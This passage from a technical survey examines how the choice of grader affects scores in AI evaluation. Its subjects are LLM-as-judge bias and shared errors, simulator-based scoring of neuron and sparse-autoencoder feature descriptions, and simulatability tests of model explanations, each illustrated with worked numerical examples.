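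Some of the datasets also left little room for improvement. On Judge's Verdict, the best judge had a kappa of 0.620 with the human labels, while humans had 0.562 with one another. A better judge can't show its advantage when the labels are this noisy. On PandaLM, the best judge reached 0.753, compared with 0.920 for humans, so limited room for improvement is a weaker explanation for the lack of progress there.

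The more accurate judges were less easily swayed by harmless padding and by the order of the answers. A measure of how strongly padding affected the verdict fell from 0.547 for the smallest Qwen3 judge to about 0.13 for the MiniMax judges. This compares different model families, so it doesn't show what an upgrade within one family would change. The newest MiniMax release, M2.7, still changed 14.7% of its verdicts when the answers swapped places, the most in its family.

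### Noticing a change in meaning

A judge that ignores order and padding may still miss what it is supposed to grade. Chen and colleagues tested seven judges on edited scientific claims. The judges rarely reacted to harmless edits, but they missed about two thirds of the edits that made a claim go beyond its evidence.

Whether an edit is harmless is a matter of judgment, so three people labelled all 478 edited claims without knowing which version was the original. The researchers kept an edit only if most annotators agreed that it had its intended effect, and dropped any type of edit on which the annotators agreed too rarely. They dropped both types of edit that were meant to lengthen a claim without otherwise changing it. One annotator often thought that an added explanatory phrase changed the claim, while the other two almost never did. The result for harmless edits therefore covers only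 formatting, tone and word order, not length.

The judges gave numerical marks. The researchers converted these into verdicts using a separate cut-off for each judge, chosen to keep at least 90% of verdicts stable under harmless edits. Without this step, a judge that changed its verdict after every edit would appear very sensitive to meaning. The judges differed widely. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its verdict on 56.1% of the edits that should have changed it, and Llama 4 Scout on 9.3%. All seven judges were small or inexpensive models, so their average is weak evidence about the strongest judges available.

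Judges changed their verdicts on 38.3% of edits that exaggerated how many cases a claim covered, but on only 26.2% of edits that exaggerated its certainty. They caught 44.5% of edits that changed "some" to "all", but only 21.0% of edits that removed a hedge such as "may". All seven judges were better at catching exaggerated coverage than exaggerated certainty, although for Llama 4 Scout the difference was tiny.

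Suppose one subject reports its findings carefully and another drops every "may". A judge like Llama 4 Scout would give them similar scores. Replacing it with a judge like Haiku 4.5, which would recognise the missing qualifications, would lower the second subject's score but barely change the first subject's. This is an interaction between judge and subject, because the effect of changing the judge depends on which subject is being graded.

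Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a judge might notice the change and still give the same verdict because the marking scale is too coarse to reflect it. The final score is the same, though, whether the judge overlooked the exaggeration or could not penalise it on that scale.

One study examined the human labels that researchers use to validate judges. A simple program that used the length, punctuation and formatting of two answers, but not the content that mattered, predicted 67.4% of the human votes on MT-Bench, where guessing would get 50%. People may prefer certain surface features, or those features may accompany better answers. Either way, part of a judge's agreement with humans can come from these features rather than from understanding the answers. The program's accuracy fell to 54.7% on RM-Bench, which deliberately presents each pair of answers in several styles.

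A judge given a detailed rubric may not base its verdict on it. In *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025) asked four judges to compare answers on five criteria, including correctness and conciseness, and then give an overall verdict. They checked how well the five marks predicted that verdict. The marks left 26% of the variation in verdicts unexplained for GPT-4o-mini, and about 90% for DeepSeek-R1-32B without its reasoning step. Most of the criteria also had correlations above 0.93 with one another, possibly because the judges formed a single impression and marked every criterion to match. When an evaluator upgrades such a judge and the overall score changes, the marks for each criterion may explain little of the change.

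### Mistakes that judges share

A panel of judges can correct some of one judge's errors by majority vote. If a judge is right 80% of the time and its errors are independent from vote to vote, a majority of five votes is right about 94% of the time. But one model's repeated votes tend to contain the same mistakes, so a majority of them improves accuracy less.

Yang and colleagues modelled this by giving each question its own probability, q, that a single vote is correct. Across questions, q follows a beta distribution:

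q ~ Beta(ps, (1 − p)s), where s = 1/ρ − 1

Here p is the judge's average accuracy and ρ is the correlation between errors on repeated votes. When ρ is near 0, q is close to p on every question, and extra votes can correct a mistake. When ρ is near 1, q is close to 0 or 1, so the judge nearly always gets the same questions right and the same ones wrong. For the judge with 80% accuracy, a correlation of 0.95 means that the majority of five votes is still right only 80% of the time.

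The Qwen3 judges had correlations above 0.94 on LLMBar and gained little from extra votes. The smallest was right on 46.3% of pairs with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five. The MiniMax judges had lower correlations, between 0.664 and 0.706, but even at 0.68, by the formula, the 80% judge gains only about one point from five votes. Predictions that assumed independence were typically off by 7.8 percentage points on LLMBar, and the beta model reduced this to 0.8.

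Mixing models from different developers should help if their mistakes differ. But these mixed panels also did worse than they would have if the judges' errors were independent, so judges from different developers shared some mistakes, or at least reacted similarly to the shared prompt.

Debate between judges produced much larger changes. Two judges gave their verdicts on LLMBar and then had up to three rounds to rebut each other. When Qwen3-1.7B debated GLM-5.1, accuracy rose by 31.7 percentage points from the first round to the final decision. Qwen3-4B and GLM-5.1 gained 24.3 points and finished at 89.7%, close to the 90.0% GLM-5.1 scored alone. The simplest explanation is that debate brought the pair up to the level of its stronger member. Pairs of similar ability gained at most 5 points. Yang and colleagues are cautious about the gains because their software counted an unreadable first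 verdict as a vote for answer A, and they didn't keep the records needed to check how often that happened.

Shared mistakes are most obvious when a model judges its own answers. Krumdick and colleagues found that, on average, judges had a higher false-pass rate for their own answers than for other models' answers. The difference was especially large when the judge had no reference or had written its own. A human reference reduced both the errors and the difference.

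Some of this difference would appear even if the judge did not favour its own answers. When a model judges its own wrong answers, they are all to questions it got wrong, which are the questions it grades worst. Other models' wrong answers include many to questions the judge can solve, so it catches more of them. The effect of the human reference fits this explanation, because the reference supplies the knowledge the judge lacked.

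A fairer test compares how the judge grades its own wrong answers with how it grades other models' wrong answers to the same questions. If the judge passes a particular mistake whichever model makes it, the problem is a shared error, and a rival that makes the same mistake will benefit too. If it passes the mistake only in its own wording, the judge is biased towards its own answers.

A strong model is right to prefer its own answers to some extent, because they are often better. Suppose an older model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, and its successor answers the same 60 and 20 more. The successor then grades both sets of answers. It grades every answer correctly on the 80 questions it can solve. On the other 20, which both models answered wrong, it repeats its own reasoning and passes 16 of its own answers, but only 6 of the older model's, which tend to contain different mistakes.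 The successor scores 96 and the older model scores 66. Of the 30-point gap, 20 points come from the successor's additional correct answers and 10 from its grading errors.

The same weakness can also hide progress. If each model had graded itself, passing all its correct answers and four fifths of its wrong ones, the older model would have scored 92 and its successor 96, so a real improvement of 20 points would have appeared as 4.

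## Scoring descriptions of neurons with a simulator

When the grader is a simulator, a program can check the simulator's predictions against the neuron's real activations, so nobody has to label the descriptions as right or wrong. But the score still depends on how well the simulator predicts activations from a description.

### OpenAI's procedure

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, developed the method at OpenAI and applied it to GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. It has four steps:

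1. The researchers run GPT-2 XL on 50,000 passages and record the neuron's activation on every token, which is a word or part of a word.
2. An *explainer*, GPT-4, sees some of the passages that activated the neuron most, along with the activations, and writes a short description.
3. A simulator, also GPT-4, receives the description and some new passages, and predicts the neuron's activation on each token.
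4. A program computes the correlation between the predicted and real activations across all tokens. A perfect score is 1, and predictions unrelated to the real activations score about 0.

Most neurons are inactive on most text, so a few random passages might not activate the neuron at all. The researchers therefore also computed "top-and-random" scores, which mix random passages with ones that activate the neuron strongly. *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024), a summary written for a class, also describes a more demanding test, which replaces the neuron's activations with the simulated ones while GPT-2 XL runs and measures how much the model's output changes. This test takes a lot of compute, and Bills and colleagues found correlation to be a reasonable substitute.

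### Two simulators, one description

Suppose an explainer correctly describes a neuron as responding to names of months. Two simulators use this description to predict the neuron's activations on the sentence "They may march in June". Simulator A predicts a high activation for any word that can name a month, so it picks out "may", "march" and "June". Simulator B also considers the context and picks out only "June".

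| | They | may | march | in | June | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real activation | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | |
| Simulator A | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0.41 |
| Simulator B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 1.00 |

A's score is the correlation between the two rows. Subtracting each row's average leaves two rows whose token-by-token products add up to 40 and whose squares add up to 80 and 120, so the score is 40 / √(80 × 120) ≈ 0.41. Both simulators used the same correct description, so the whole difference of 0.59 between their scores is a grader effect. B would still have scored 1.00 if it had predicted 5 for "June" instead of 10, because correlation doesn't depend on scale.

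Now suppose the neuron responds to spelling, so that its real activations are 10 on "may", "march" and "June". This makes the description slightly wrong. It scores 1.00 with simulator A because A's mistake happens to match the neuron's behaviour, and 0.41 with simulator B because B follows the description correctly. Replacing A with B would therefore raise the score of the correct description and lower the score of the faulty one.

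### What the 2023 scores showed

More than 1,000 of the 307,200 descriptions scored at least 0.8, but the vast majority scored poorly. OpenAI added that most of the well-explained neurons were not very interesting.

Bills and colleagues also varied the size of each model in the procedure. Atkinson and Feucht report that scores rose slowly as the explainer grew. Larger simulators also did better, but did not match human performance. Scores dropped sharply as the model containing the neurons grew, and OpenAI suggested that later layers might be harder to explain. Since GPT-4 was both explainer and simulator, replacing it with a stronger model would have improved both the descriptions and the simulator's ability to use them, so a higher score would not have shown how much each contributed.

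Using one model as both explainer and simulator creates another problem, as *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2024) points out. If the explainer misunderstands a concept, a simulator with the same misunderstanding will still predict the activations well. The two could even share a code that people can't read. The paper therefore recommends using different models, and choosing a simulator that makes the same predictions a person would make from the same words. Bills and colleagues had also worried about hidden codes, and checked that people preferred the descriptions with higher scores.

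The researchers got their highest average score by searching for *directions*, which are weighted combinations of neurons. They started with a random direction and had GPT-4 describe it and simulate its activations. They then held the simulated activations fixed and adjusted the weights so that the direction's real activations matched them more closely. They repeated both steps many times. In layer 10, the resulting directions scored 0.718 on average, compared with 0.147 for ordinary neurons. About 98.5% of neurons scored below 0.718.

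Normally the description has to fit the neuron, but here the search also changed the direction to fit the simulator's predictions. GPT-4 could predict some directions well, but part of the 0.718 score may come from tuning them to one simulator. Scoring the same descriptions with a different simulator would show how large that part is.

### Sparse autoencoder features

Many neurons respond to several unrelated concepts, so no short description fits them. Researchers now often describe the features of a *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) instead. An SAE is a small network that rewrites a layer's activations as a sum of directions. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, give the formula, which is, leaving out a constant:

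x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

Here x is the list of activations in the layer, each d is a learned direction, and each z is the strength of that direction on the current token. There are many more directions than neurons, but nearly all the z values are zero on any one token. The SAE is trained to reconstruct x accurately with few active directions. Each direction and its strength z together form a *feature*, which ideally corresponds to a single concept.

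A single layer can have tens of thousands of features, and simulating every token for each one takes a lot of compute. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) introduced tasks that need less compute because the simulator only answers yes or no.

In *detection*, the simulator reads a feature's description and five short passages, then predicts which passages activate the feature. If the description is about the tight end position in American football, it should pick a passage about the Patriots tight end Rob Gronkowski and reject one about months in *The Lord of the Rings*. In *fuzzing*, some words in each passage are marked, and the simulator predicts whether those words activate the feature. It should accept a passage with "tight end" marked and reject one with "about" marked. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) estimates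 that detection and open models made scoring about 150 times cheaper.

Fuzzing and detection take less compute than simulation, but they rank descriptions somewhat differently. Across 600 features, the rank correlation with simulation was 0.70 for fuzzing and 0.44 for detection. Fuzzing is closer to simulation because both test individual words. A description can score well on detection by identifying the right kind of passage without identifying the right word in it.

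### Changing the simulator

Paulo and colleagues also tested larger and smaller Llama 3.1 models as explainers and simulators. The table gives the median share of correct answers, with fuzzing first and detection second. Guessing would score about 0.50.

| | 70B simulator | 8B simulator |
|---|---|---|
| 70B explainer | 0.76 / 0.74 | 0.69 / 0.69 |
| 8B explainer | 0.70 / 0.70 | 0.67 / 0.67 |

Using the smaller simulator lowered the scores of the larger model's descriptions from 0.76 to 0.69 for fuzzing and from 0.74 to 0.69 for detection. Using the smaller model to write the descriptions lowered scores by about as much.

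The size of the drop also depended on the explainer. The larger explainer scored 0.06 higher than the smaller one in fuzzing with the 70B simulator, but only 0.02 higher with the 8B simulator. These small differences are uncertain because scores varied widely between features, but they suggest that a weak simulator can hide part of an improvement in the descriptions. Even the 70B simulator may have had this problem. It gave nearly identical scores to descriptions by Llama 70B, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and people, either because the descriptions were equally good or because it could not use the extra detail in the better ones.

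Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, compared simulators on the original OpenAI task, using descriptions that GPT-4 had written for 400 neurons in GPT-2 XL. GPT-4's published predictions averaged 0.160. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.125, which was not significantly different. Jev, a commercial model that chooses between fixed answers instead of writing text, scored 0.197. When Chen shuffled the descriptions among the neurons, Jev's score fell to 0.017, so nearly all of its score depended on having the right description.

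Jev's lead over GPT-4 also depended on how Chen measured it. About 0.027 of the 0.037 difference came from predicting which passages would activate the neuron more overall, and only 0.010 from predicting which tokens within them would activate it. Jev had no lead in rank correlation. OpenAI's data had been public since 2023, so Jev may have been trained on it.

Newer work uses several kinds of grader, so the scores come from different tasks as well as different models. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* names OpenAI's simulation method and Delphi, the software that grew out of work by Paulo and colleagues, as the two dominant systems. Korznikov and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini for detection. *ScopeSAE* (2026) uses GPT-4o as a judge instead of a simulator, having it read a feature's top passages and rate the feature against a rubric.

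### Testing GPT-4's most confident descriptions

A high simulation score does not guarantee an accurate description. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) randomly sampled 300 GPT-2 XL neurons whose descriptions had scored at least 0.8. GPT-3.5 used each description to list words and phrases that should activate the neuron, and the researchers put these into test sentences. They also searched a large collection of text for words that did activate the neuron, and had GPT-3.5 decide whether the description covered them. Over 95% of the test sentences were valid when checked manually.

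Only 64% of the examples that fitted a description activated its neuron, and the descriptions covered only 50% of the examples that did activate it. The average F1, which combines the two rates, was 0.56. One neuron described as "days of the week" responded to a sentence about Wednesday and to one about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence, but not to one about Thursday. Descriptions paired with random neurons had an F1 of zero, so GPT-4's descriptions did contain information about the neurons.

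These results are compatible with high scores because each score used only ten passages, five with strong activations and five chosen at random. Suppose a neuron responds to "2000" but is described as responding to "2000 and 2001". If one passage in 1,000 contains "2001", there is only about a 0.5% chance that any of the five random passages will reveal the mistake. Even with a perfect simulator, this description would therefore almost always get a perfect score.

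Huang and colleagues also tested whether the neurons affected the model's output in the way the descriptions implied. If a group of neurons represents years, copying their activations from "The year after 2000 is" into "The year after 2023 is" should make the model answer 2001. They ran such tests on numbers, verbs, times and places, which together covered 80,000 of the descriptions. On most tasks, choosing neurons by GPT-4's descriptions and scores worked no better than choosing them at random. Choosing them by how closely their activations followed the concept worked much better. In the first layer, the top 20% of neurons chosen this way accounted for 80% of the effect.

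OpenAI had already acknowledged much of this. When it announced the method, it said that a score of 0.8 meant a description covered most of a neuron's *strongest* activations, warned that high-scoring descriptions might fail on unusual text, and noted that the method did not address a neuron's effect on later computation. Huang and colleagues partly blamed the choice of single neurons, since the model may spread a concept across many of them. Paulo and colleagues responded to the causal criticism with a score based on how strengthening a feature changes the model's output. SAE features scored higher than random ones, and some features with poor descriptions of what activates them had clear effects on the output.

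### Features of an untrained model

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested whether a high score shows that the model learned the feature. They trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights. Llama 3.1 70B wrote descriptions of 100 features from each SAE and then did the fuzzing task.

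In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the results for trained and randomised versions overlapped. As a control, the researchers gave the trained model fresh random numbers in place of each word, so a repeated word got different numbers each time. Fuzzing scores then stayed close to 0.5, which is chance level.

The control suggests that the high scores came from features that respond to single words. A random network still processes a repeated word consistently, so an SAE can find a feature for that word. One feature in a randomised model responded to "small", and one in a model that had not begun training responded to "papers". Such features are easy to describe and simulate. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider variety of words, but the average fuzzing score did not reflect this difference.

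One reply is that these high scores are correct but are not evidence that the model learned something complex. If a feature responds to "papers" and the description says so, the description deserves a good score, whatever produced the feature. Heap and colleagues largely agree, and say their results do not show that SAEs fail on trained models. They also note that Bricken and colleagues had earlier found a clear difference between trained and random single-layer models. In Heap and colleagues' results, small randomised models scored relatively low, and the gap between randomised and trained models narrowed as model size increased.

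The scores can also show when an SAE has learned nothing. Paulo and colleagues applied a completely random SAE to a trained model, and its features scored 0.55 in fuzzing and 0.54 in detection, compared with 0.76 and 0.74 for a trained SAE.

Partly random SAEs are harder to tell apart from trained ones. Korznikov and colleagues started an SAE with random directions and kept each one close to its starting point. It scored 0.88 in detection, against 0.90 for a fully trained SAE. But each direction could still turn by up to about 37 degrees, which leaves room for learning. In a stricter version, they chose at random what each feature responded to and did not let training change it, and about 30% of the features still scored above 0.7.

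### Checking the scores themselves

Even with a perfect simulator, a score can also mislead because of the formula that compares predictions with activations. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) gives the example of a neuron that responds to pets. The description "animal" is too broad, but it gets full marks from a formula that only checks whether a description covers every picture that activates the neuron. A formula that only penalises false predictions gives full marks to "dog", which is too narrow but never wrong about a picture it covers.

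They tested 18 formulas by removing half the labels for a correct concept, as if the description were too narrow, and by adding labels, as if it were too broad. A reliable formula should give a lower score in both cases, but only five did. Correlation was one of them, but it failed on top-and-random samples, which Bills and colleagues had used. The area under the ROC curve, which Heap and colleagues used for fuzzing, also failed.

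Simulation scores also depend on the choice of test passages. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) kept Gemini Flash as the simulator and measured the share of variation in scores that came from stable differences between features. When they drew a new random set of passages, that share was about zero for simulation scores in both models they tested. When they only reworded the descriptions, it was 0.86 and 0.93. Fuzzing scores were much more sensitive to rewording, with shares of 0.24 and 0.27. Average scores were fairly stable, so an average over many features is more reliable than any single feature's score.

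Test passages can reveal the answer. Chen examined fuzzing tests stored on Neuronpedia, a public website for SAE features. Most passages that activated a feature had been cut so that the strongest activation fell on the ninth of 17 tokens. Answering yes whenever the ninth token was marked, without using the description, scored 0.979, while the language models scored 0.838. The website does not store the marks, so Chen reconstructed them from the software. A rule based only on the number of marks, which depended less on that reconstruction, scored 0.969.

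It is unclear whether the language models used these patterns. In the few cases where the position of the marks pointed to the wrong answer, the models rarely chose that answer. But a simulator can learn such patterns if researchers train it on this kind of data. Chen trained a small model to predict activations in Neuronpedia's passages, and it scored 0.526 on new features. The same kind of model trained without descriptions scored 0.438, so the descriptions added only 0.088.

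Chen cut new passages at random points so that position would no longer be a clue, and compared two simulators on 49 features. Jev scored 0.331 with the right descriptions and 0.013 with shuffled ones. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.194 and 0.019. Subtracting the shuffled scores leaves 0.318 for Jev and 0.175 for Llama, although both were given the same descriptions. The subtraction removes the score each simulator could get without the right description, but not the difference in how well the two simulators used the right one.

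## Predicting a model's decisions from an explanation

A simulator can also predict the decisions of a whole model. Suppose a bank's model refuses a loan, and the explanation is that the applicant has been in their job only a short time. A reader who sees this explanation should be better at predicting the model's decisions about other applicants. *Simulatability* is how well a reader, either a person or a simulator, can predict a model's outputs. Researchers score the explanation by the reader's accuracy.

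Many readers could assess a loan application themselves, and if they would usually make the same decisions as the model, they can predict its decisions without an explanation. By contrast, hardly anyone knows in advance what a neuron in GPT-2 responds to. Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024), in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, note that it is difficult to ensure that people use the explanation and not their knowledge of the world.

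### One explanation, two readers

In a hypothetical test, two readers predict the same 100 model decisions with and without an explanation. The weak reader predicts 50 correctly without the explanation and 62 with it. The strong reader, who knows more about the task, predicts 80 correctly without it and 83 with it.

| Reader | Without explanation | With explanation | Uplift | Normalised gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
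| Weak | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.12 | 0.24 |
| Strong | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.03 | 0.15 |

The raw score is 21 points higher with the strong reader, although the explanation helps that reader with only three decisions. *Normalised gain* divides the uplift by the largest uplift that was possible for that reader:

normalised gain = (with − without) / (1 − without)

Without the explanation, the weak reader made 50 errors and the strong reader made 20. The explanation removed 12 of the weak reader's errors (24%) and 3 of the strong reader's (15%). If an evaluator replaced the weak reader with the strong one, the explanation would look better by raw score but worse by the other two measures.

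### High scores without an explanation

Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, tested how much simulators depend on explanations. They repeated and extended ConSim, a 2025 test that some of them helped design. ConSim scores explanations of text classifiers, such as one that guesses a person's occupation from a short biography. The simulator reads a task description, up to 20 example texts with the classifier's predictions, and an explanation of how the classifier works. It then predicts the classifier's output on 20 new texts. The researchers choose the texts so that the classifier is right on half of them and wrong on the other half.

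The original test covered only concept explanations, which use words to describe directions inside the classifier. The replication added attributions, which show how much each word contributed to a prediction, and rationales, which are written justifications. It used six datasets and four simulators: Qwen 3.5 9B, Gemma 4 12B, Phi-4 and Llama 3.1 8B. Concept methods ranked in broadly the same order as in 2025, with sparse autoencoders near the top.

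However, the explanations added little. With Qwen, Gemma and Phi-4, concept explanations generally raised scores one to three points above those from a matching prompt without them. Attributions significantly helped only Qwen, and rationales did not reliably help any simulator. Llama's average score fell with every kind of explanation. Poché and colleagues suggest that Llama's results could be dismissed because it was the weakest of the four simulators. Leaving Llama out would also make the explanations look more consistently useful, so the choice of simulators affects the conclusion.

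The scores without explanations were surprisingly high. Given only the task description and the class names, simulators scored above 0.7 on several datasets. Always giving the correct label would score only 0.5, because the classifier is wrong on half of the texts. To reach 0.7, even a simulator that matches all 50 correct predictions in every 100 must also match 20 of the 50 errors, without having seen any of the classifier's predictions. This is possible if both models misread the same texts. For example, both might label a surgeon's biography as a physician's if it mostly describes general practice.

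On IMDB film reviews, the simulators predicted the classifier poorly because they were good at the task themselves. Given only the task description and class names, they identified the correct sentiment over 90% of the time but agreed with the classifier on only about half of the reviews.

Adding examples or explanations rarely changed the simulator's prediction. On average, two kinds of prompt led to the same answer on 77–90% of texts. The content of the explanation didn't seem to matter much either. One method described the dentist class with words like "D.D.S." and "teeth", and another listed "Scholarship", "Ph.D." and "Professor" as evidence against that class. Both scored 0.712 on biographies of dentists, physicians and surgeons. Telling the simulator to reproduce the classifier's output even when it disagreed generally lowered the score.

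Explanations helped most clearly on GoEmotions, where the classifier has to separate similar labels such as anger and annoyance. Simulators did worse there without explanations, so explanations had more room to help. This fits the hypothesis that simulators mostly do the classification themselves, but Poché and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't prove they ignore the explanations. The explanations may contain little information that the simulators didn't already have.

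The simulators had at most 15 billion parameters and answered without a reasoning step. Their training data probably included the datasets, or enough other information to solve the tasks anyway. A larger model might make better use of an explanation or depend on it even less.

### Hiding the class names

One version of ConSim replaces the class names with labels such as Class_0 and Class_1, which is meant to stop simulators from doing the task themselves. A simulator may recognise a surgeon's biography but not know which label means "surgeon", so without examples or an explanation it can only guess.

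An explanation can reveal what the labels mean. To demonstrate this, Poché and colleagues added an explanation that only names each class, such as "surgeon" for Class_0. It doesn't describe how the classifier makes its decisions, but the simulator can now classify the biographies itself and translate its answers into the labels.

This explanation scored 2.2 points higher than the best real method and 13.8 points higher than no explanation when the class names were hidden. With the names visible, its score was within 0.2 points of the score with no explanation.

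Removing class names from the explanations wouldn't stop them from revealing the labels, because "D.D.S." and "teeth" also identify the dentist class. A real method may therefore score well partly because its explanations reveal the labels. A more knowledgeable simulator could also work out the labels from vaguer hints, which would raise an explanation's score even though it described the classifier no better.

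When a test hides the class names, Poché and colleagues recommend including an explanation that only reveals those names, to measure how much it scores. They also recommend testing on more of the classifier's errors, since a simulator that merely solves the task will fail to predict them. They further advise choosing new or difficult tasks, running enough random samples to measure small differences, and reporting results separately for several simulators. They favour better language models as simulators, but better models can solve more tasks unaided, so the tasks have to become harder as the simulators improve.

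### Explanations that contain the answer

An explanation that ends "so the answer is exhaustion" lets the reader predict the model's output by copying the answer. ConSim avoids this because the simulator gets no explanations for the texts it is tested on. In many other evaluations, the reader sees an explanation of the same decision they have to predict.

Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, proposed a correction for such cases. They trained a small language model, T5-Base, to predict another model's answer from the question, the explanation or both. In their method, an explanation *leaks* if the simulator can predict the answer from the explanation alone. They calculate the uplift over the question alone for each group and average the two results:

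adjusted score = ½ × (average uplift of leaking explanations + average uplift of non-leaking explanations)

Suppose 90 of 100 explanations leak and have an average uplift of 0.20, and the other 10 mislead the simulator and have an average uplift of −0.10. The overall uplift is 0.17, but the adjusted score is 0.05 because it weights the two groups equally. Hase and colleagues do not treat leaking as a fault in itself, and they estimated that about 85% of the human explanations in one dataset leaked.

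The correction changed the ranking on CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday life. Explanations from one of the tested models gave the simulator the highest raw accuracy in the comparison, 92.3%, but an adjusted score of −1.3 points. Human explanations gave it a raw accuracy of 90.1% and an adjusted score of 14.7 points.

The adjusted score still depends on the simulator. For human explanations of whether one sentence follows from another, the score was 4.3 points with T5-Base and −1.1 with RoBERTa-Large. Retraining the T5 simulator from other random starting points gave 1.7 and 5.3, so some of the difference may be due to chance.

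The simulator also determines which explanations count as leaking. Three of the researchers did the same task by hand on 600 examples and found 87 leaks that T5 had missed, while T5 flagged 45 explanations that they had not. A simulator that detected more leaks would move explanations into the leaking group, which could change the score even if its other predictions stayed the same.

### Predicting the answer to a related question

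Newer studies make copying less useful by asking about a different input. The reader sees the model's answer to one question and predicts its answer to a related one, first without the explanation and then with it. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models' explanations of their own answers on 7,000 pairs of questions. In one pair, a model checks for heart disease in two patients who differ only in age. If its first answer depended on age, a good explanation should mention age.

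Five simulators made the predictions. Averaged over all five, every model's explanations had a positive uplift, from 3.8 to 10.8 points, and the normalised gains, calculated here from the published accuracies, ranged from 11% to 37%. Each simulator's results follow the pattern of the two readers above.

| Simulator | Without explanation | With explanation | Uplift (points) | Normalised gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
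| Qwen3-32B | 65.0% | 76.9% | 11.9 | 34% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 66.9% | 77.8% | 10.9 | 33% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 68.2% | 79.5% | 11.3 | 36% |
| GPT-5 mini | 77.9% | 83.2% | 5.2 | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79.4% | 84.2% | 4.8 | 23% |

The two strongest simulators had about half the uplift of the others. Normalising narrows the gap but doesn't close it. The comparison is imperfect because these two made about 20,000 predictions each, while the others made 122,000 each.

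Part of the gap arises because the weaker simulators tend to expect too much change, and the explanations raised their scores partly by correcting this. When a model gave the same answer to both questions, Qwen3-32B wrongly predicted a change 39% of the time without the explanation and 20% with it. For Gemini 3 Flash, the figures were 17% and 12%.

The size of the uplift also depends on what the baseline includes. In the main test, the simulator always saw the model's first answer, and the explanations of Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, had the lowest normalised gain of all 18 models. In a separate test on the Qwen 3 family, the baseline left out the first question and answer, and Qwen3-0.6B had the highest gain. It gives nearly the same answer to everything, so the gain in this test included the large benefit of seeing one of its answers.

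Mayne and colleagues also replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. For the GPT-5 models, the normalised gain fell from 35.9% to 31.7%. Across the five model families, the replacements kept 88–95% of the original gain. They interpret the advantage of a model's own explanations over the replacements as evidence that models have some knowledge of their own decision-making. But most of the gain came from reasoning that another model could supply from the question and answer alone.

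*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) also found a large difference between simulators. On yes-or-no questions, explanations produced an average uplift of about 0.31 when the simulator was GPT-3.5 Turbo and 0.15 when it was the stronger GPT-4.1.

Much of GPT-3.5 Turbo's uplift came from guessing more often. The simulators could decline to guess, and declining counted as a wrong prediction. In one test of GPT-4's step-by-step explanations, GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy rose from 0.476 to 0.807. The share of questions it guessed on rose from 57% to 91%, while the accuracy of its guesses rose only from 84% to 88%. The extra guesses alone would have produced about 0.29 of the 0.33 uplift.

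Hong and Roth also tested 28 volunteers, who had to guess every time. Explanations raised the volunteers' average confidence from 3.2 to 4.4 out of 5, but their accuracy only from 0.614 to 0.634.

Changing the simulator can also change how explanations compare. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026), a model answered questions about Wikipedia passages. One kind of explanation quoted the sentence that had most influenced the answer, and another also picked out the most important words. For Llama 3 8B, with GPT-5 mini as the simulator, the uplift was 16.9 points for the sentence alone and 8.9 for the sentence with the important words. With DeepSeek-R1, it was 3.9 points for both. Llama's step-by-step reasoning had the highest uplift with either simulator, at 24.0 points with GPT-5 mini and 17.9 with DeepSeek-R1.

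The simulators in this study did not see the passage, so a quoted sentence could raise the score by giving them facts they needed for the second question, even if it revealed nothing about the model. With GPT-5 mini, quoting a random sentence gave an uplift of 4.5 points. The choice of sentence therefore accounted for most, but not all, of the 16.9 points.

### When the reader has little room to improve

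If a hospital wants to know whether explanations help its doctors predict a diagnostic model's decisions, a small uplift can be a fair result, because doctors who can already predict those decisions gain little from explanations.

Uplift is a much less fair way to compare explanations tested with different readers. In the two-reader example, a perfect explanation could add at most 20 points for the strong reader and 50 for the weak one.

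Normalised gain corrects for this only if both readers' errors are equally easy to remove, but the strong reader's errors are probably on the hardest decisions. Suppose the weak reader makes the same 20 errors as the strong one, plus 30 on easier decisions. The explanation removes 3 of the 20 shared errors for each reader and 9 of the weak reader's other 30. It is equally useful to both readers on the hard decisions, but the weak reader's normalised gain is 24% and the strong reader's is 15%. A fairer comparison would test both readers on the same hard decisions.

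Some prediction errors are unavoidable because the model is inconsistent. Mayne and colleagues asked two models the same questions repeatedly and calculated the score of a reader who always predicted each model's most common answer. The highest possible normalised gain was 77.8% for Qwen3-32B and 91.0% for Gemma 3 27B. The models' explanations produced nearly equal gains of 35.6% and 34.9%, but these are 46% and 38% of the maximum for each model.

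Normalised gain also becomes unstable when the baseline is high. With 100 decisions, one more correct prediction raises the gain by 2 percentage points if the baseline is 0.50, and by 20 if the baseline is 0.95.

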